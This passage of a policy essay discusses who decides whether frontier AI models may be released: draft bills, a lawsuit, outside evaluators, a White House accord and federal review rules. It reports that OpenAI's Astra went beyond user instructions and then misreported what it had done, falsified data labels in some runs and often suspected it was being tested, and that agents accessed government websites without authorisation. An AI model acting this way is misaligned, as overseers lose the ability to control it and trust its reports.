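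The critics also object that evaluators could certify themselves, though they would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so tightening the rules would take another act of Congress. Hashim still considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI systems that do AI research.

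In June, Anthropic wanted existing state rules to stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposal, according to Quartz (2026). The leaked draft would override some of those rules. A company spokesperson, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), said the draft represented the framework Anthropic had promoted since June and contained "sensible policies". After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. The most important complaint, about the court requirement, remains largely unanswered.

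Anthropic has an obvious reason to want a judge involved, since officials had taken its models offline in an afternoon. Under its draft, the government would probably have lost in June, because the public evidence about the jailbreak falls far short of showing an imminent threat to more than 50 people. But the same procedure would apply if someone published a working jailbreak for biological weapons and the developer refused to act, and a judge who took even a few days to hear the evidence could rule too late.

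The FRONTIER Act lets officials act for up to 45 days with almost no court involvement, while Anthropic's draft requires them to go to court before they can act at all. Both weaknesses would be smaller if an order took effect immediately but lapsed after a week unless a judge confirmed it.

### The suit to freeze new models

On 12 November, four non-profits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI from developing or deploying new models. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They point to cyberattacks by AI systems and to the companies' own statements that the technology could destroy humanity. They argue in their complaint that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products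 "as inevitable". This argument is a direct challenge to the defence that nobody can build perfect safeguards.

The groups rely on a general California law against unfair competition and claim that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computers. To sue under this law, a plaintiff must have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, and California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in a 2023 case.

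A freeze will be much harder to get. California judges can decline an unfair competition claim that would require them to do a regulator's work, and deciding when five companies may release AI models closely resembles that work. The judge would also need a test for ending the freeze. According to Slashdot's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026), the freeze would last until the companies can address the risks. If that means eliminating the risks, it might never end. If it means reducing them to a tolerable level, the judge would have to set that level without a statute that defines it.

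A ruling that sets a general limit on AI risk therefore seems unlikely. But if the case survives the early motions, the companies might have to hand over unpublished internal risk estimates. Congress could also affect the suit. The FRONTIER Act preserves state laws that apply to everyone, probably including the law at issue here, but Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft would stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

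### From disclosure to a ban on release

The table orders the texts roughly from those that let the developer decide on release to those that forbid it. The last column shows how each text would apply to a narrow jailbreak like Amazon's.

| Text | What can stop a release | Effect of one narrow jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and RAISE as enacted | The developer's own framework | The developer does what its framework promises |
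| AI Kill Switch Act | An order after a serious incident | None, if testers found it |
| Anthropic's draft | A court that finds an imminent risk of mass harm | Probably none |
| FRONTIER Act | An order over a present or impending catastrophic risk | A suspension, if it opens the way to catastrophic harm |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer's criteria, or the Commission | A new assessment, and withdrawal if the risk is no longer acceptable |
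| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Residual risk that is not acceptable | A repair if feasible, and withdrawal if the remaining risk is too high |
| SB 1047, and RAISE as first passed | An unreasonable risk of critical harm | A ban only if it makes the risk unreasonable |
| "No jailbreak allowed" | Any jailbreak | A ban until nobody can get through |
| The November suit | A court order against all new models | None, because the freeze applies anyway |

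A rule that no jailbreak may succeed would be stricter than every law and bill in the table. All of them take into account how much harm could follow, and most use a qualifying word such as "acceptable" or "unreasonable" that lets some risk remain. Any successful jailbreak would break a no-jailbreak rule, however little harm could follow. In practice, the rule would come close to the freeze that the November plaintiffs want, although it would also apply to models already on sale.

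The milder demand, to fix a reported jailbreak or withdraw the model until the fix is ready, falls in the middle. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could require this if officials could show a catastrophic risk. The officials who reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass in June were asking for far more. California and New York had each considered a less strict rule, a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, but neither had enacted it.

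## Who decides that a model is safe enough

No enacted American law limits the risk a frontier model may pose, so the limit depends on who can stop a model's release. That could be the developer, an outside evaluator, an executive agency or a court. The developer knows the most about the model but profits from releasing it, while the others know less or have less power to stop the release.

### The developer

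A developer has the training records, test results and logs, and it can stop a release with an internal decision. But each time it does, it loses money and gives rivals a chance to gain ground.

In September 2026, OpenAI held back its own model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The new version gave up on tasks less easily, and OpenAI had to weigh that advantage against the risk that the model would take unauthorised actions. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that, in tests, the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done. Inaccurate reports make such behaviour more dangerous because the user is unlikely to notice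 that anything went wrong.

The decision shows that a developer's own tests can stop a release, but the circumstances were unusual. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. It announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Jain gave no measure of "the bar" in the reported remarks, so outsiders can't tell how far short of it the model fell, or whether OpenAI would apply the same bar under less public pressure.

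### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator has less to gain from a model's release than its developer does. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Giving evaluators enough access to learn anything useful is harder than keeping them independent.

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or work against their developers, tested OpenAI's Astra this way over three days. It found that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41–51% of samples Astra wrote that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved better than it would elsewhere. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence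 about Astra's alignment either way.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that a test of the final version misses risks from models that staff already use inside the company. Such a test also can't show whether the company's monitors cover all of that use. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access to its systems, are meant to fill these gaps.

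In October, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

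That power mattered in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators write that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a reasonable motive, since publishing such details could increase the risk the report was about. But readers have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check most of the evidence behind it.

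Even so, the access was useful. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in August Anthropic publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. METR read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Without the private version, nobody outside Anthropic could have known how close to two the estimate was.

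In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire offers less. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

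The nonprofit lab Transluce has published the terms of its assessment pilot with OpenAI in unusual detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models and selected internal tests. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publicly report which requests OpenAI declined. An unredacted version of its findings goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

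Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of the arrangement, under which OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumours, but also makes it hard to report a problem that only insiders can see. By early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) was reporting that the limits on access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thinks it falls well short of what Altman promised.

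These first assessments at OpenAI mainly concern whether models behave as intended during training and internal use. They would not have settled a dispute like the one over Fable 5, which was about outsiders getting past a public model's safeguards. Evaluators could assess that too, but their main power would still be to publicize their findings, and a developer that disagrees can release the model anyway.

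### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI announced the Astra delay, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the accord's four layers: controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

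The accord now has deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for board reviews and minimum standards for internal controls. Reuters gives the date for the standards as 31 January 2027.

The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before the standards are ready. That may not matter much, because hiring an auditor is only the start of an audit. What the standards cover matters more. An auditor can confirm that a company tests for jailbreaks, records them and reports them to its board, and still not judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Unless the January standards limit that risk, each company will still decide how much is acceptable.

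### An executive agency

A government agency can have intelligence about attackers that developers lack, and it can restrict a model against the developer's will, as the Commerce Department did in June. The order that was supposed to govern federal reviews gives the government much less power than that.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government select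 together.

Those 30 days come before release to partners, not to the public. The order doesn't limit how long a model can stay with the partners. It states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance. It also states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that disagrees with an NSA designation can't use the order to challenge it.

The Next Web reports that an earlier, stricter draft had a mandatory 90-day review period, and that Trump cancelled its signing on 21 May over concerns that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". Some critics thought the final order was too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", as quoted by California Insider. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that a voluntary scheme has gaps if a major developer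 declines to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was an early test of how voluntary the reviews were. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the order against Fable 5. At the government's request, it first released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news". The government approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

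Officials reportedly finished the framework for such reviews in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has seen it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could weaken safety testing by excluding one of the best teams, the UK AI Security Institute, which found a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours.

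### Licensing in all but name

Frontier developers do not formally need a licence to sell their models. The argument that they need one in practice starts with the export controls, which showed what could happen to a company that resisted a request. OpenAI then accepted a request to limit its release and waited for approval before going further. The left-leaning Center for American Progress concludes that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already called it a de facto involuntary regime for approving models in advance.

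An informal scheme is also harder to challenge than a formal one. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a permit scheme that Congress had not authorised. But when officials make a request and a company agrees, there may be nothing for a court to block. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, warned in June that companies could come to feel they have to follow the order's voluntary steps.

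The evidence for calling this licensing is mostly circumstantial, because nobody knows what officials would have done if OpenAI had refused. It is still persuasive for the summer of 2026, because the request to OpenAI came only two weeks after the order against Anthropic, and a company that had just seen a rival lose its best model would have had to take the request seriously. Whether the description still fits depends on what the unpublished framework contains.

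The government has some good reasons for keeping part of its process secret. A hacking benchmark may include attack methods or unpatched software flaws. If developers knew the exact tests, they could also train models to do well on them without making the models safer. Officials also have reasons to avoid lengthy procedures. A model that can break into bank systems could do damage within days, and a frontier model may be obsolete before officials finish writing a formal rule. A quick informal review also gets new models to defenders sooner than the 90-day review Trump rejected.

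De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable, but argues that officials can publish the rules while keeping their tests secret. Export control officials have done this for decades. They publish thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption and performance figures for computing hardware, but keep their assessment methods classified. For AI, officials could publish the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review. They could also publish how many models they review, how long each review takes and how it ends, since none of this would help an attacker much.

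Without published criteria, outsiders also could not easily tell favouritism from an honest decision. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access but not the Democratic National Committee, or approves one company's model while holding back a competitor's. It offers no evidence that either has happened. Companies dislike the uncertainty too, and Axios' *AI+ Government* describes them as having to navigate "personalities and broader politics as much as policy". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals.

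A court is better protected from these pressures, and both sides have to obey its orders. But a judge knows only what the parties present, usually has no expertise in testing models, and may take months to decide what an agency could decide in an afternoon. Judges are therefore better placed to check whether officials had evidence and followed their own rules than to decide whether a classifier is strong enough.

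### When the evidence is thin

Whoever decides can make two kinds of mistake:

| | The model is safe enough | The model is too dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Released** | Correct | Mistake: people suffer harm that a block would have prevented |
| **Blocked** | Mistake: people lose a useful model for nothing | Correct |

When nobody can tell whether a model is safe enough, the burden of proof determines whether the more common mistake is blocking safe models or releasing dangerous ones. Suppose developers finish 100 models, of which 90 are safe enough and 10 are too dangerous. Testing correctly clears 40 of the safe models and identifies four of the dangerous ones. The evidence on the other 56 is inconclusive, though 50 of them are safe and six are dangerous.

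If developers must prove that a model is safe, all 56 stay blocked, including the 50 harmless ones. If the government must instead prove that a model is dangerous, the same tests and results allow all 56 to be released, including the six dangerous ones.

Which rule is better depends on the cost of each mistake. If blocking a safe model costs the public $100 million on average, 50 such blocks cost $5 billion. Putting the burden of proof on developers is then cheaper if each dangerous release would do more than about $830 million of damage on average. Damage on that scale is plausible from a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but not from a jailbreak that helps with petty fraud. So developers should probably have to prove more when the worst outcome is catastrophic or irreversible.

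Better testing reduces both mistakes. If further work correctly settled half of the inconclusive cases of each kind, the first rule would block 25 safe models instead of 50, and the second would release three dangerous ones instead of six. Shifting the burden of proof only replaces one mistake with the other. This is a strong argument for giving evaluators more than three days.

Apollo's test of Astra is a real example of inconclusive evidence, since it would not have helped OpenAI prove that the model was well aligned or a government prove the opposite. OpenAI took on the burden of proof for Astra's hacking abilities. It tightened its controls because it could not rule out that the model was Critical, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu.

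The outcome for Fable 5 in June depended largely on who had the burden of proof. The model would probably have stayed online if officials had needed public proof that the jailbreak unlocked Mythos's hacking abilities. To prove that it did not, Anthropic would have had to run its comparison with other models first, and it published those results only on 30 June. The licence requirement put the burden on Anthropic, but officials do not appear to have told the company on 12 June what proof would satisfy them.

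The timing of a review matters too. Delaying a release denies users a model they have never had, but withdrawing a model after release also interrupts work that depends on it. That is a reason to require stronger evidence for a withdrawal. An official could fairly reply that a dangerous model also does more harm once millions of people can use it. Reviewing a model before release avoids much of this conflict, provided that reviewers look for the right things.

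### What fair process costs in time

Most elements of fair process would not have slowed the order against Fable 5, though officials who fear an attack may think they have no time for fair process.

Officials write a known standard in advance, so they don't have to spend time writing it in an emergency. It also lets a developer predict whether its model will need a review. De Mooy wants the developer to know this before training ends, when it is easier to change the model or its release plan.

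**Written reasons** need not take long either. Officials could describe the technique, the ability it appears to unlock and the repair they want on a single page, without revealing secret sources. This could even speed up the response, because engineers need a description of the flaw to repair it. De Mooy would limit redactions to what national security requires and have officials state in every decision how the restriction could be lifted.

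**Equal treatment of rivals** takes somewhat longer because officials have to test the same technique on other companies' models. They could do this after issuing a first temporary order. If a rival's model gives the same dangerous help, restricting only one company sends attackers and customers to its competitor. If the rival's model doesn't give that help, the government has much better evidence for treating the first company differently.

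**An appeal** can also follow the order. De Mooy proposes one to another government authority, which could include people cleared to see the secret evidence. It has to be quick, because the controls on Fable 5 lasted less than a month.

**Time to fix the problem** is the element that conflicts with speed. If attackers are already using a jailbreak against hospitals, a developer can't expect a week to repair it while the model stays fully available. If the only evidence is a researcher's report that few people have seen, a delay of a few days is much less likely to matter. In cases between these two, temporarily blocking the affected subject can give the developer time to make the repair.

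A deadline for the government's review raises a similar problem. De Mooy wants a maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. This gives officials a reason to finish and keeps a company from suffering because an agency is short of staff. But the public would bear the risk if the agency ran out of time, and a developer could exploit the deadline by delaying access.

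Starting the testing period only when testers have a working version would remove that incentive. It would also cover honest mistakes, such as the wrongly configured version of GPT-5.5 that kept the UK institute from checking OpenAI's final safeguards. With that rule, releasing most models by default after the deadline seems reasonable. For a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, a safer default would be to keep it with vetted partners until the tests are complete, because a mistaken release, unlike a mistaken delay, may be impossible to undo.
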